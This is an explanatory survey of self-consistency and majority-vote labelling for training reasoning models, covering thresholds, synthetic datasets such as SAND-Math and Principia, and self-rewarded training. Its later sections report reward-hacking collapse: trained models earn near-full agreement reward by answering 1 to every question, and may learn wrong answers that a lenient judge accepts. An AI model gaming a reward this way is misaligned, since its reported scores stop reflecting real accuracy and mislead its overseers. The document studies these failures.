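Each threshold also has only one result. With 5,000 test problems, sampling error on a score near 16% is about half a point, so the one-point differences between neighbouring thresholds are weak evidence. The 2.6-point drop at six of eight votes is harder to attribute to sampling error. Loose thresholds might have done worse without the weights, since a question with eight different answers passes the lowest threshold but gets a weight of zero.

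In the main experiment, retention depended heavily on the task. Of 6,700 original training problems in each dataset, the four-of-eight rule produced pairs from 5,300 on GSM8K (79%) and about 600 on MATH (9%). "Self-Consistency Preference Optimization" raised the threshold to 0.7 on GSM8K and 0.6 on MATH for the second round, because the trained models' answers were more consistent. High agreement can also reduce the number of pairs, since a question on which all the rollouts agree has no losing answer and yields no pair. For these questions, the method drew eight extra rollouts with more randomness to find a losing answer.

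"Self-Consistency Preference Optimization" used a much looser rule for ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles whose answers are whole grids of names and attributes. In the first round, a puzzle was kept if at least two of 16 grids matched. About 400 of the 1,000 puzzles met this threshold, and after two rounds accuracy had risen from 11.6% to 18.1%. Two votes are strong evidence here because two faulty solutions rarely produce the same grid. Somers' D, a rank correlation that reaches 1 when more votes always go with correctness, was 0.92 on ZebraLogic, 0.80 on GSM8K and 0.68 on MATH. It also varied with the number of rollouts. On GSM8K it was 0.39 with two rollouts, 0.65 with four and 0.89 with 16, so votes among five rollouts are a less reliable guide to correctness than the votes among eight in this study.

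### Later uses of the same idea

Some later systems keep the preference pairs but change what counts as a matching answer. *RobustFlow* (2025) applies the ScPO loss to workflows, the plans by which an AI agent splits a job into steps. Two workflows match if they have the same structure after being converted to a standard form. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to judge answers to questions about images. For questions with short answers, it pairs the majority answer with a random alternative and requires at least five identical responses. Over four rounds, the judge's accuracy on one benchmark rose from 38% to 54%, but part of its training data came from captions with deliberately inserted errors, which involved no voting.

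Other work handles questions with intermediate agreement differently. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) accepts unanimous answers at once, has the model reflect on its conflicting answers when uncertainty is moderate, and defers the most uncertain questions to a later round. *RESTRAIN* (2025) reports that the chance that the majority is right fell almost linearly as its vote count dropped, which makes any single cut-off look arbitrary.

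Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat all of these methods as one kind of training, in which the objective scores how several outputs relate to each other instead of scoring each output alone. They recommend combining it with an objective tied to ground truth to rule out trivial solutions, such as a model that agrees with itself perfectly because it answers 0 to every question.

### Voting on pixels

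Ni, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning*, tested every possible threshold for one to ten rollouts. They gave a video generator a photograph and a phrase such as "the green chair on the left", and had it paint the matching object red. Each rollout yields a mask, the set of painted pixels. Votes are counted separately for each pixel, and the final mask includes the pixels painted by enough rollouts to meet the threshold. The score is the area shared by the final mask and the true object, divided by the total area they cover together, averaged over 100 phrases. A single rollout scored 0.372.

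| Votes needed | Score with 5 rollouts | Score with 10 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.247 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.323 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.384 | 0.304 |
| 4 | 0.441 | 0.330 |
| 5 | 0.455 | 0.366 |
| 6 | – | 0.402 |
| 7 | – | 0.436 |
| 8 | – | 0.462 |
| 9 | – | 0.487 |
| 10 | – | 0.440 |

With five rollouts, each increase in the number of votes required improved the result, but requiring only two votes did worse than not voting. With six or more rollouts, the best rule required all but one to agree. The generator tends to paint too many pixels, and the extra ones vary between rollouts, so a strict vote removes much of the excess. Some errors recur across rollouts, however, and even among pixels that all ten rollouts painted, only 64.6% belonged to the right object.

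This sweep measures the quality of the combined answer and involves no training. A stricter rule removes pixels from a mask but leaves the number of examples unchanged, so the table has no equivalent to the shrinking dataset on MATH.

When the same researchers did filter training data, for a task in which the generator steers a figure through a maze, they required only three of eight paths to match. The fine-tuned model then solved 84.0% of a set of small test mazes. Fine-tuning on rollouts selected with the true solutions gave 84.7%, only 0.7 points more, while fine-tuning on random rollouts gave 72.7%.

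They then used reinforcement learning against stored majority paths, to keep the model from settling on a useless answer such as an empty mask. On a larger set of mazes, valid solutions rose from 66.1% after fine-tuning to 95.6% after reinforcement learning, compared with 98.9% when the reward was based on the true maze. In most of the remaining failures, all four sampled rollouts moved into the same hole, which a reward for agreement can't penalise.

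### Filtering by the probability of an answer

In *Generate-Then-Validate*, Wei, Stamper and Carvalho (2026) filtered questions by answer probability instead of votes. They had Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, write 8,200 multiple-choice questions on environmental science, of which 6,043 passed a check for malformed text. They then shuffled each question's four options, added "none of the above" and measured the probability Phi-2 gave to each option's letter. They kept a question if the probability of one of the original options exceeded a set threshold.

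An option's probability is similar to the share of votes it would get over very many samples if the model answered without reasoning first. An option with a probability of 95% would win all five votes in a set of five such samples about 77% of the time. A 95% threshold is therefore strict, and it kept only about 2,856 of the 6,043 questions (47%).

Wei and colleagues judged quality by comparing Phi-2's answers with those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa rose from 0.67 with no probability filter to 0.91 at the 95% threshold, but it measures agreement between the models rather than label accuracy. On 64 questions that seven science teachers also answered, Phi-2 matched the teachers' majority on 58 and Gemini on 57, and the two models gave the same wrong answer on four, which kappa counts as successes.

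### Why the best threshold differs

On MATH, stricter thresholds reduced an already limited supply of problems that the model could answer consistently. With pixels, the only harm from a stricter threshold was losing parts of the true object, which outweighed the benefit only at ten of ten. Phi-2 could easily write 200 questions per topic, and no model was trained on the result, so the experiment could not show any harm from discarding data. Its curve could keep rising to 95% whether or not a set filtered that strictly would be worth training on.

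The agreement threshold a task needs also depends on how many answers are possible. A pixel is either painted or not, so at least five of ten rollouts always agree, and a bare majority is weak evidence that the label is correct. A model guessing at random among five options would give at least two matching answers in five rollouts 96% of the time. Maze paths and puzzle grids can be wrong in so many ways that requiring a few matches excludes most scattered errors. That is why three of eight could work for mazes and two of 16 for puzzles, while masks needed nine of ten.

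Both teams used gold labels to choose their thresholds. Prasad and colleagues tuned theirs on about 800 held-out problems for each of the two mathematics datasets, and Ni and colleagues used a small labelled set. The MATH experiment also changed label accuracy and dataset size together. Training on 700 pairs at every threshold would separate their effects. If the six-of-eight threshold then produced the best model, a developer who could generate more problems could keep that threshold and sample until the dataset was large enough.

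## SAND-Math and Principia: labelling synthetic questions once, before training

In two published datasets, SAND-Math and Principia, a large model writes the questions, so a developer can generate replacements for any that the agreement threshold removes. The same model answers each question several times. If enough of the answers agree, a program stores the majority answer as the label, and a smaller model later trains on the stored questions and labels. The labels stay fixed during training, as in the stored-label test by Shafayat and colleagues.

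### Two matching answers out of two

*SAND-Math* (Manem, Brahma and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of olympiad-style problems built at the chip maker AMD. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 23,437 questions from short prompts for different branches of mathematics. The same model then solved each question twice, and a question stayed only if both answers matched. This rule kept 17,578 questions, or 75%.

Two of two is still much stricter than two of five, because five rollouts contain ten pairs that could match and two rollouts contain only one. In Example B, the invented mixed set, an easy question passes with probability 0.8² = 0.64 and a hard one with 0.4² = 0.16. On a question with a concentrated error, two right answers match with probability 0.04 and two copies of the most common wrong answer match with probability 0.36. After weighting each group by its size, two of two keeps 45% of the questions,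 and 84% of their labels are right. Four of five kept 46% with 85% of labels right, so on this mixture two of two filters about as well as four of five with fewer rollouts. Two of five kept 87% of the questions.

Further filters then cut the dataset in half:

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 writes the questions | 23,437 |
| Both answers match | 17,578 |
| Remove near-duplicates and overlaps with test sets | 16,281 |
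| Keep those that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gets wrong | 9,211 |
| Remove those too similar to text on the web | 8,842 |

The difficulty filter in the fourth row can raise the share of wrong labels, because it counts Qwen as wrong whenever Qwen's answer differs from the stored label, even if the label is the mistake. If 5% of the 16,281 labels were wrong, nearly all of those 814 questions would pass the filter, since Qwen would match a wrong label only by making the same error. They would then make up almost 9% of the 9,211 questions that remain. These questions have no gold labels, so the true figure is unknown.

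Manem and colleagues used the data for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate complete solutions, rather than for reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct averaged 44.4% on four mathematics benchmarks before training and 69.1% after training on 500 SAND-Math problems. Training on 500 problems from OpenR1-Math, a collection of real-world problems, gave 70.3%. Adding the 500 SAND-Math problems to LIMO, a small hand-curated set, raised the average from 71.5% to 73.3%, while adding the OpenR1-Math problems raised it to 72.5%. Differences of about one point mean little because two of the four benchmarks are AIME contests with only 30 problems each.

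Adding a larger set of 1,500 problems gave 72.9%, or 74.4% when DeepSeek-R1 first rewrote the questions to be harder. Even these runs used only a fraction of the 8,842 questions available, so losing a quarter of the questions to the vote can't have hurt. But no run included questions that failed the vote, so the results don't isolate the vote's effect.

### Five of eight, when the answers are formulas

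The Principia Collection is about 28 times larger. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) took 9,573 topics from a mathematics and a physics subject catalogue. They had GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, write 40 graduate-level questions on each topic, for a total of 382,920. Every answer is an equation, inequality, interval, set, matrix or piecewise function. The same model checked each question for validity and answered each valid one eight times. They kept a question if at least five of the eight answers were equivalent.

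The final dataset has 248,748 questions, 65% of the original number. Aggarwal and colleagues give a single total of 134,172 removed questions, which includes those that failed the validity check because they asked several things at once, didn't call for the intended type of answer or gave the answer away. The vote therefore kept at least 65% of the questions that reached it. If the validity check removed 10% of the questions, the vote kept 72% of the rest, and if it removed 25%, the vote kept 87%.

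Counting the votes is harder than for the Henry problem, because two correct formulas can look quite different.

1. It lists the distinct strings among the eight answers and counts how often each occurs.
2. GPT-OSS-120B judges every pair of strings as equivalent or not. Five distinct strings need ten judgements, and eight need 28.
3. The program tests each verdict of "equivalent" against the others. If two formulas really are the same, any third formula should match both or neither. The program computes the fraction of the other strings for which this holds and cancels the verdict if the fraction is below 0.6.
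4. It groups the strings, using a standard method called union-find. Any chain of surviving links puts strings in the same group, even if the judge called the two ends of the chain different.
5. It adds up the votes in each group. If the largest group has at least five, one of its strings becomes the label. The program picks the shorter of two strings, or the one closest to the median length if there are more.

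Suppose the right answer is y = (x + 1)². Three rollouts write the right-hand side as (x + 1)², and three others write it as (1 + x)², x² + 2x + 1 and 1 + 2x + x². The last two rollouts wrongly give x² + 1. The judge compares the five distinct strings in pairs and gets nine of the ten pairs right, but it also calls x² + 2x + 1 equivalent to x² + 1. It gives those two strings opposite verdicts against each of the other three, so the pair scores 0 and the program cancels the link. For the correct link between (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1, the verdicts match on two of the three other strings, so the link scores 0.67 and is kept. The correct group therefore has six votes, and the question stays.

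Without the third step, that single false link would have joined all five strings, and the program would have recorded a unanimous vote. But with only three correct forms, the same mistake by the judge would have lowered the correct link's score to one half, and the program could have cancelled that link and split the correct votes.

### Right answers written differently

Exact string comparison would find at most three matching votes in this example and discard a question that the model had answered correctly six times out of eight. Rule-based checkers handle some rewriting, but Aggarwal and colleagues found that they often fail on complicated answers. One checker treated −4ni and −4in as different because the letters were in a different order and one version used an upright i. It also rejected a correct infinite product because its index was m instead of n. A matrix or a piecewise function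 can be written in more ways than a number, so strict matching removes more of the questions with complicated answers, which this dataset was built to provide.

Strict matching can also produce wrong labels when the threshold is low. If the six correct rollouts had ended in six different strings, the two identical wrong answers would have led the vote, and a rule requiring two votes would have accepted x² + 1 as the label.

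Aggarwal and colleagues had people label 168 pairs of answers to test how well different judges recognise equivalent ones. They chose only pairs on which Math-Verify, the rule-based program, disagreed with OpenAI's o3 model. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human labels on 95% of the pairs and Math-Verify on 6%. Choosing the pairs this way makes the comparison unfair to Math-Verify, but the result shows that o3 was nearly always right when it disagreed with Math-Verify.

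### Hard questions and broken questions

A model-written question can omit information needed to solve it. Aggarwal and colleagues found the same fault in existing physics problems while building a benchmark. One problem was to find the ratio of the work done by two gases in an engine cycle shown in a figure, but the figure was missing. Rollouts on such a question can fill in the missing information differently and reach different answers. Manem and colleagues therefore treat matching answers as a sign that the question is well posed, as well as that the label is right.

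This makes strict thresholds more attractive for synthetic questions than for exam questions. On MATH, every discarded problem had a correct answer that the model might have learned from. Some of the synthetic questions discarded because samples from DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-OSS-120B disagreed probably had no single correct answer, and removing those improves the dataset. But voting can't distinguish them from questions that are merely hard. Using a stronger model might help, since its samples should converge on one answer to a hard question, while any answer to a question with missing information would still rest on a guess. Voting also misses a flawed question if every rollout makes the same assumption about the missing information.

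### Reinforcement learning on the Principia labels

Aggarwal and colleagues trained four small models on the collection with GRPO, sampling 32 rollouts per question. GPT-OSS-120B compared each rollout's answer with the stored label and assigned the reward. The researchers tested the trained models on PrincipiaBench, a set of existing problems whose answers are also formulas, and on two benchmarks with simpler answers.

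| Model | PrincipiaBench | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 12.8% → 22.9% | 27.4% → 39.7% | 8.0% → 15.5% |
| OctoThinker-8B-Long-Base | 3.8% → 19.1% | 11.7% → 33.6% | 0.8% → 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 11.3% → 29.7% | 18.1% → 43.6% | 12.5% → 22.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 41.2% → 48.5% | 53.7% → 57.5% | 71.9% → 81.1% |

Some of the gain probably comes from models learning to give usable answers rather than from better reasoning. Two of the untrained models scored well below the 25% that guessing would give on GPQA, which suggests that many of their responses contained no usable answer. The last row is more convincing evidence of better reasoning, because that model could already give usable answers before training.

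Qwen3-4B-Base scored 29.7% on PrincipiaBench and averaged 31.8% over all the benchmarks after training on Principia. It scored 27.4% and averaged 30.5% after training with the same judge on DeepScaleR, a set of human-written competition problems. Model-generated questions and labels therefore did at least as well overall as human-written competition problems, although DeepScaleR was slightly ahead on GPQA and AIME 2024.

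The choice of judge mattered much more. Training on Principia with Math-Verify as the judge raised the overall average only from 13.3% to 16.3%, presumably because correct rollouts often received no reward. General-verifier, a small model trained to compare answers, agreed with the human labels on 83% of the 168 pairs, yet training with it lowered the average to 9.5%. Of the pairs it accepted as equivalent, 17% were not, compared with 3% for GPT-OSS-120B. A model in training may learn to produce wrong answers that such a judge accepts.

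The four learners were all weaker than GPT-OSS-120B, the model that supplied the votes. It scores 58.1% on PrincipiaBench, so its sampled answers could agree on questions that the learners usually got wrong. That advantage shrinks as small models improve. *Autodata* (2026) notes that the newer Qwen3.5-4B can already solve many Principia problems, and describes a team of AI agents that writes harder ones.

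### Three of five against two of five

Jerge and Evans (2026), in *NoisyCoconut*, measured both thresholds on the same sets of answers. They wanted to let a model decline to answer when it is unsure, and they did not train any model on the results. They added random noise to a model's internal state as it began each question, to produce five different lines of reasoning, and counted how many ended in the same answer. The noise makes this different from ordinary sampling, though perhaps only slightly. In a check on GSM8K, five paths without noise reached 76.4% accuracy and five with noise reached 78.2%.

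The table shows five of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. GSM-Symbolic is a variant of GSM8K, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The percentages are calculated from the published counts, which total between 800 and 1,000 questions per combination. As in the earlier examples, both rules discard ties.

| Model and benchmark | Three of five: retention, accuracy | Two of five: retention, accuracy | Labels gained: right, wrong |
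|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Symbolic | 81%, 83% | 92%, 81% | 64, 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 88%, 84% | 94%, 81% | 23, 31 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 69%, 87% | 86%, 74% | 37, 105 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 93%, 74% | 95%, 73% | 2, 10 |
| gpt-oss-20B, MMLU | 92%, 38% | 94%, 38% | 4, 8 |

The value of the extra questions varies widely. For Llama on GSM-Symbolic, answers with two votes were right 62% of the time, nearly as often as answers with three (65%). For the DeepSeek model, lowering the threshold added almost three wrong labels for every right one. In all 15 combinations, answers with two votes were right less often than answers with three or more, so raising the threshold never lowered label accuracy, unlike in Example B.

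On multiple-choice questions the two rules barely differ, because five votes spread over four options nearly always produce a majority or a tie. For gpt-oss-20B on MMLU, answers on which all five paths agreed were right 39% of the time, barely more than the 37% for a single path. Jerge and Evans had to modify how they ran this model because the standard method gave unusable output, which may partly explain the result.

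### Whether filtering pays

*OpenThoughts* (2025), a large set of experiments on training data for reasoning, tested several ways of filtering answers. For each filter, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 write 63,200 answers, applied the filter and trained on 31,600 of those that passed. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct each time and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks, according to *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, the conference version of the paper.

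On mathematics, keeping a random half of the answers gave an average of 41.6%. Every other filter scored lower, including one based on majority consensus and one that used a GPT model to verify the answers (40.0%). Training on all 63,200 unfiltered answers gave 41.9%, which is not clearly better given a standard error of about 0.4 points. The researchers decided not to filter answers.

One possible reason is that agreement favours easy questions. In the same project, selecting questions that drew long responses from a model, which tend to be harder, raised the mathematics results by about 4 points over random selection. A consensus filter tends to remove hard questions, which could cancel any benefit from cleaner labels. The learner was also imitating full solutions. A long solution with a wrong last line can still teach useful steps, but under GRPO the final answer decides the whole reward.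 *OpenThoughts* didn't test data for reinforcement learning, so its result is weak evidence against filtering there.

A much smaller experiment did include GRPO. *A GSM8K Study Comparing Pseudo Labeling for SFT and GRPO* (2025) started with 1,000 labelled problems and added 4,000 more with labels from a vote of eight. Only 52% of those added labels were right. The study trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, and tested it on 500 problems.

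| Training data | Fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 gold labels | 27.0% | 32.6% |
| 1,000 gold labels and 4,000 pseudo-labels | 26.8% | 30.6% |
| 5,000 gold labels | 32.4% | – |

Fine-tuning on the extra 4,000 problems did not improve accuracy, although the same number of problems with gold labels raised it by more than 5 points. With GRPO, accuracy was 2 points lower, but the margin of error on each score is about 4.5 points, so the difference may be due to chance.

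A threshold of six votes out of eight kept 981 of the 4,000 problems and raised label accuracy to 93.7%. It removed about 97% of the wrong labels and a little over half of the right ones, a far better trade-off than any threshold achieved on MATH. Fine-tuning still reached only 27.6%. The study suggests this was because the model could already solve the problems on which its votes agreed. SAND-Math and Principia avoid this because their votes come from a stronger model than the learner, and SAND-Math also removes every question on which the learner's answer already matches the label. The GSM8K study reports no GRPO run on the 981 problems, but such a run might also have gained little, since unanimous rollouts produce no update under GRPO.

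## Self-Rewarded Training: rewarding every majority answer until accuracy falls

Unlike SAND-Math and Principia, TTRL and Self-Rewarded Training (SRT) take the majority vote over answers from the model being trained, and they repeat the vote at every step. Neither TTRL nor SRT sets an agreement threshold. The most frequent answer becomes the label even if few rollouts gave it, so nearly every question stays in the training set.

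### Training on the test questions

TTRL samples 64 rollouts for each question, counts all of them as votes and trains on 32 of them. *TTRL* applied the method to one benchmark at a time, training the model on the benchmark's questions without their answers and then testing it on the same questions. The table gives accuracy before and after training, averaged over 16 rollouts per question.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
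|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% → 15.8% | 28.6% → 48.9% | 32.7% → 73.0% | 24.9% → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

Every model improved on all three mathematics benchmarks. The two Qwen2.5-Math models started close to the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA Diamond, and they improved very little or got worse. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark also improved its scores on the others. As with ScPO, a trained model's single answers could be more accurate than the untrained model's majority vote.

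The largest gains overstate how much mathematics the models learned. TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 from 32.7% to 73.0%. But the instruction-tuned version, already trained to answer questions in the expected form, starts at 73.2% according to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. TTRL raised that version's score by only 4.7 points. The two papers used different sampling settings, so the comparison is rough.

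These runs were also short. The model went through the 30 AIME questions 80 times, the 83 AMC questions 30 times and MATH-500 ten times, so no run included more than about 5,000 questions, counting repeats.

### Near gold labels, then a fall

Shafayat and colleagues trained on much larger sets and kept the test questions separate. At each step, SRT samples 32 rollouts for each of 16 questions and uses each rollout as both a vote and a training example.

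The updates use a method called RLOO, which compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the other rollouts instead of the average of the whole group. On the Henry problem, where three of five rollouts matched, each matching rollout's reward is 0.5 above the average of the other four, and each of the other two is 0.75 below. The differences from the whole group's average are 0.4 and 0.6, so RLOO's updates are a quarter larger but point in the same direction. A small penalty also discourages the model from moving away from its starting point.

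Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems, once with SRT and once with gold labels, and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC.

| Training set | Questions | SRT compared with gold labels | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12,000 | About equal at its peak | After more than two passes |
| AIME 1983–2023 | 919 | About equal | None in ten passes |
| DAPO, harder competition problems | 17,398 | Peak at about 75% of the final gold-label score | After 400–600 steps |

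At its peak, SRT had roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy on all three sets. On DAPO, accuracy at first rose as fast as with gold labels, but it peaked after only 400 to 600 steps. At 16 questions per step, that is 6,400 to 9,600 questions, before the model had seen every problem once. Gold-label training kept improving past that point. Two passes through MATH, an easier set, take 1,500 steps, so training there went at least two and a half times as long before any fall in accuracy. The ten passes through the old AIME problems lasted only about 570 steps, too few to show whether a longer run would have stayed stable.

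On DAPO, test accuracy fell abruptly as agreement between rollouts rose sharply and the model moved far from its starting point. After 1,200 steps, the model answered 1 to every question, along with a few meaningless words. Its whole response to a problem about perfect squares was "espionage" and a boxed 1. The larger Qwen3-14B-Base also collapsed on DAPO, but it stayed stable on MATH and gave mixed results on the AIME problems.

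### Why answering 1 to everything earns the full reward

The majority reward depends only on whether rollouts agree. A model that solved every question every time would earn a reward of 1 on each rollout, and so would a model that always answered "1". A model that solves each question 60% of the time and otherwise makes scattered errors earns 0.6 on average. It can earn more by becoming more accurate or by giving one fixed answer more often. On hard questions, the fixed answer is easier to learn because it doesn't depend on the question. Gold labels would reward that answer only on the few questions where it was right.

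Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, work out how ordinary updates can lead a model there. They give answer k to question x the score

ℓₖ(x) = wₖ · h(x) + bₖ.

Here h(x) is the model's internal state just before it writes its answer, and wₖ determines how well answer k fits that state. The last term, bₖ, is the same for every question. The model turns the scores into probabilities, and adding d to bₖ multiplies the odds of answer k by e^d on every question.

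1. On some questions, the answer 1 wins the vote, rightly or wrongly. The update makes it more likely on those questions.
2. Part of that update raises b₁, so the answer 1 becomes more likely on every other question too.
3. On some of those questions, it overtakes the previous leader. Suppose a correct answer has a probability of 50% and the answer 1 has 30%. Raising b₁ by 1 changes these to 33% and 54%.
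4. These questions now reward the answer 1 and penalise the correct answer, which raises b₁ further.
5. Eventually all rollouts end in 1, and with equal rewards the updates stop. If a rollout occasionally gives another answer, it loses the vote, and the update makes that answer rarer still.

Gold labels stop the loop at step 4, because a question's label stays the same however often the model answers 1. With majority-vote labels, nothing in the reward favours the correct answer once it is no longer the most common answer. The proof assumes that the other answers' scores stay fixed and that the penalty for leaving the starting point is weak compared with the reward. It shows that training will move a model close to this state into it, but not that every training run will come close.

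The penalty can encourage the model to change its answer without changing its working. It applies to each token (a word or piece of a word) that becomes more or less likely than it was under the starting model. Replacing a final answer can therefore incur a smaller penalty than replacing a whole solution, because it affects only a token or two rather than possibly hundreds.

### A run that converged on 1

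Ye and colleagues observed this loop in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which they trained on 7,500 MATH problems with eight rollouts per question. Each rollout earned one point for matching the majority and one for a readable answer. The average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 out of 2, while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the last 50 steps, almost every rollout gave 1 as its final answer, which matches about 2.4% of the gold answers and so accounts for the remaining accuracy.

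The trained model still wrote out much of its reasoning. One problem asked for the sum of the two values of x at which a fraction's denominator, 3x² + 5x + 2, is zero. The model found −2/3 and −1, added them correctly to get −5/3, and then gave its final answer as 1. Its probabilities for answer tokens had moved far from the starting model's, but those for reasoning tokens had moved much less. In the SRT run on DAPO, the reasoning disappeared as well, possibly in part because that run had a smaller penalty for diverging from the starting model.

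To test whether the answer tokens drive the collapse, Ye and colleagues left them out of the update. The vote still determined each rollout's reward, but the reward affected only the working before the answer. With this change and a reward proportional to each answer's vote share, training stayed stable for ten passes through the data, and accuracy stayed close to that of the gold-label run. They then restored part of the answer tokens' reward signal. Training remained stable at a quarter of the usual signal, but accuracy declined gradually at half and collapsed quickly at three quarters.

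Accuracy fell less with a stronger starting model. Qwen3-14B-Base rose from 76.3% to 79.8% on the MATH validation problems under majority voting, then dropped to 75.1% by the end of ten passes. With the answer tokens left out, it finished at 80.3%.

### Thirty questions with almost no correct labels

A model can also become confidently wrong when most of its labels are wrong from the start. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* tracked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as it trained on the 30 questions of AIME 2025. Before training, only 0.8% of the model's answers were correct. Label accuracy stayed near zero while the average vote share rose towards 1 and the model's accuracy fell to zero. Because the model's most common answers were wrong, drawing more rollouts would not have helped.

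Accuracy could not have fallen by even one point, so the rise in vote share is more informative. It shows that rising agreement is not evidence of learning, even on a set small enough to check by hand. A model can also reach full agreement without answering 1 to everything, because consistently giving a different wrong answer to each of the 30 questions earns the same reward.

The same paper reports a worse failure on 1,351 multiple-choice mathematics questions from the MMLU-Pro test, where the outcome depended on the strength of the starting model.

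| Model | Before training | After TTRL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 39.5% | 10.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 53.6% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.4% | 76.1% |

These scores come from the end of a fixed training period. Choosing the best checkpoint instead would give better scores, but that requires gold labels.

### What decides when the fall begins

He and colleagues argue that the starting model largely decides how long training can continue before it collapses. They first analyse a single question. Suppose its majority answer has probability p and β is the strength of the penalty for leaving the current model. If training continued with the same label until it reached the best possible balance of reward and penalty, the answer's new probability would be

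p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

The odds of the majority answer are thus multiplied by e^(1/β). With β set to 1, a majority answer's probability would rise from 60% to 80%. A real update produces only part of this increase, but repeated updates push the probability towards 100%. The model increasingly gives what was already its most common answer, which He and colleagues call sharpening.

Ye and colleagues found that sharpening can make a model's single answers more accurate while reducing the number of questions it solves across several attempts. After Qwen2.5-7B trained on the AIME 2024 questions with majority rewards, a single answer was right 15.6% of the time, up from 4.4%. But the share of questions it could solve at least once in 16 attempts fell from 30% to 20%, or from nine questions to six. The same happened on AMC with eight attempts. On MATH-500, where the model was already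 stronger, both measures rose.

The analysis by He and colleagues assumes that a question's majority answer never changes. If so, the trained model would eventually always give its original majority answer, and its accuracy on the training questions would equal the untrained model's voting accuracy, which is usually higher than its single-answer accuracy. Sharpening can therefore explain the early improvement, but it can't explain a fall from 44.0% to 2.4%. Accuracy can fall that far only if correct answers that once won the vote start losing it, as they do in step 3 of the feedback loop.

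He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. Majority voting matched or beat gold labels at first, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They varied the sampling randomness, the number of questions per update, the number of rollouts and the penalty, and training eventually failed under nearly every setting. Combining the most stable choices delayed collapse to about 1,000 steps, which is roughly four passes through the data, or about 70,000 questions. The SRT run peaked after fewer than 10,000 questions. The models and settings differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap suggests that tuning can delay collapse considerably.

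They also tried four rewards based on the model's confidence in its own text, and these failed in other ways. One led to very short answers and two to repetition. Majority voting was among the slowest to degrade. With one of the confidence rewards, they trained the model on 25 problems separately, 100 times each. Its answers changed between right and wrong on only three problems, and on the other 22 it became surer of its original answer. Yet training on a problem where the model was mostly rewarded for wrong answers could still change its answer to a different, unseen problem from wrong to right.

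He et al. conclude that collapse is inevitable in long training on large datasets, but that small datasets are safe because training on them changes the model only locally, even when its initial answers are wrong. The AIME 2025 run suggests a narrower claim, that training on only 30 questions may limit how far the damage spreads to other tasks but doesn't stop the model from converging on wrong answers to those questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a stronger model, stayed accurate when Shafayat et al. trained it with SRT on the 30 questions of AIME 2024. It soon gave the same answer on every attempt at nearly every question, and without disagreement between attempts, training stopped changing the model.

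Because the starting model matters so much, He and colleagues propose using collapse to test how much a model could gain from reinforcement learning with gold labels. They train the model briefly on its own majority answers and record the step at which it collapses. A later collapse indicates a larger potential gain.

### Correct answers that stop winning

The decisive change occurs when a correct answer loses its majority, which can be seen only by following each problem through training. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) did this for TTRL with three models and two benchmarks in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. The models reliably solved 44.5% of problems before training and continued to do so. Accuracy fell on 21.6% of problems, while the models learned to solve only 0.7% that they had previously failed. These proportions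 differed greatly between models, as the MATH-500 results show.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Problems that got worse | Problems newly learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.9% → 52.1% | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.2% → 81.0% | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.9% → 89.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Qwen3-4B gained 36 points while learning almost no new problems, so nearly all of its improvement came from more reliably giving answers it could already reach. Llama's average rose even though it got worse on more than half of its problems. If both figures describe the same stage of training, some of those losses must have been partial, because losing all of those problems completely would have capped its accuracy at 46.2%. The ratio of 31 worsened problems to each learned one therefore doesn't measure how large the losses were.

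Lin and colleagues then looked at the problems that ended up worse or had been wrong throughout. For Llama on MATH-500, the correct answer won the vote on these problems about 58% of the time early in training and almost never in the final third. Some decline is guaranteed because they selected problems that ended badly, so the timing is more informative. Correct answers remained competitive for about the first third of training on MATH-500 and disappeared sooner on the harder AIME contests. Problems that got worse rarely recovered.

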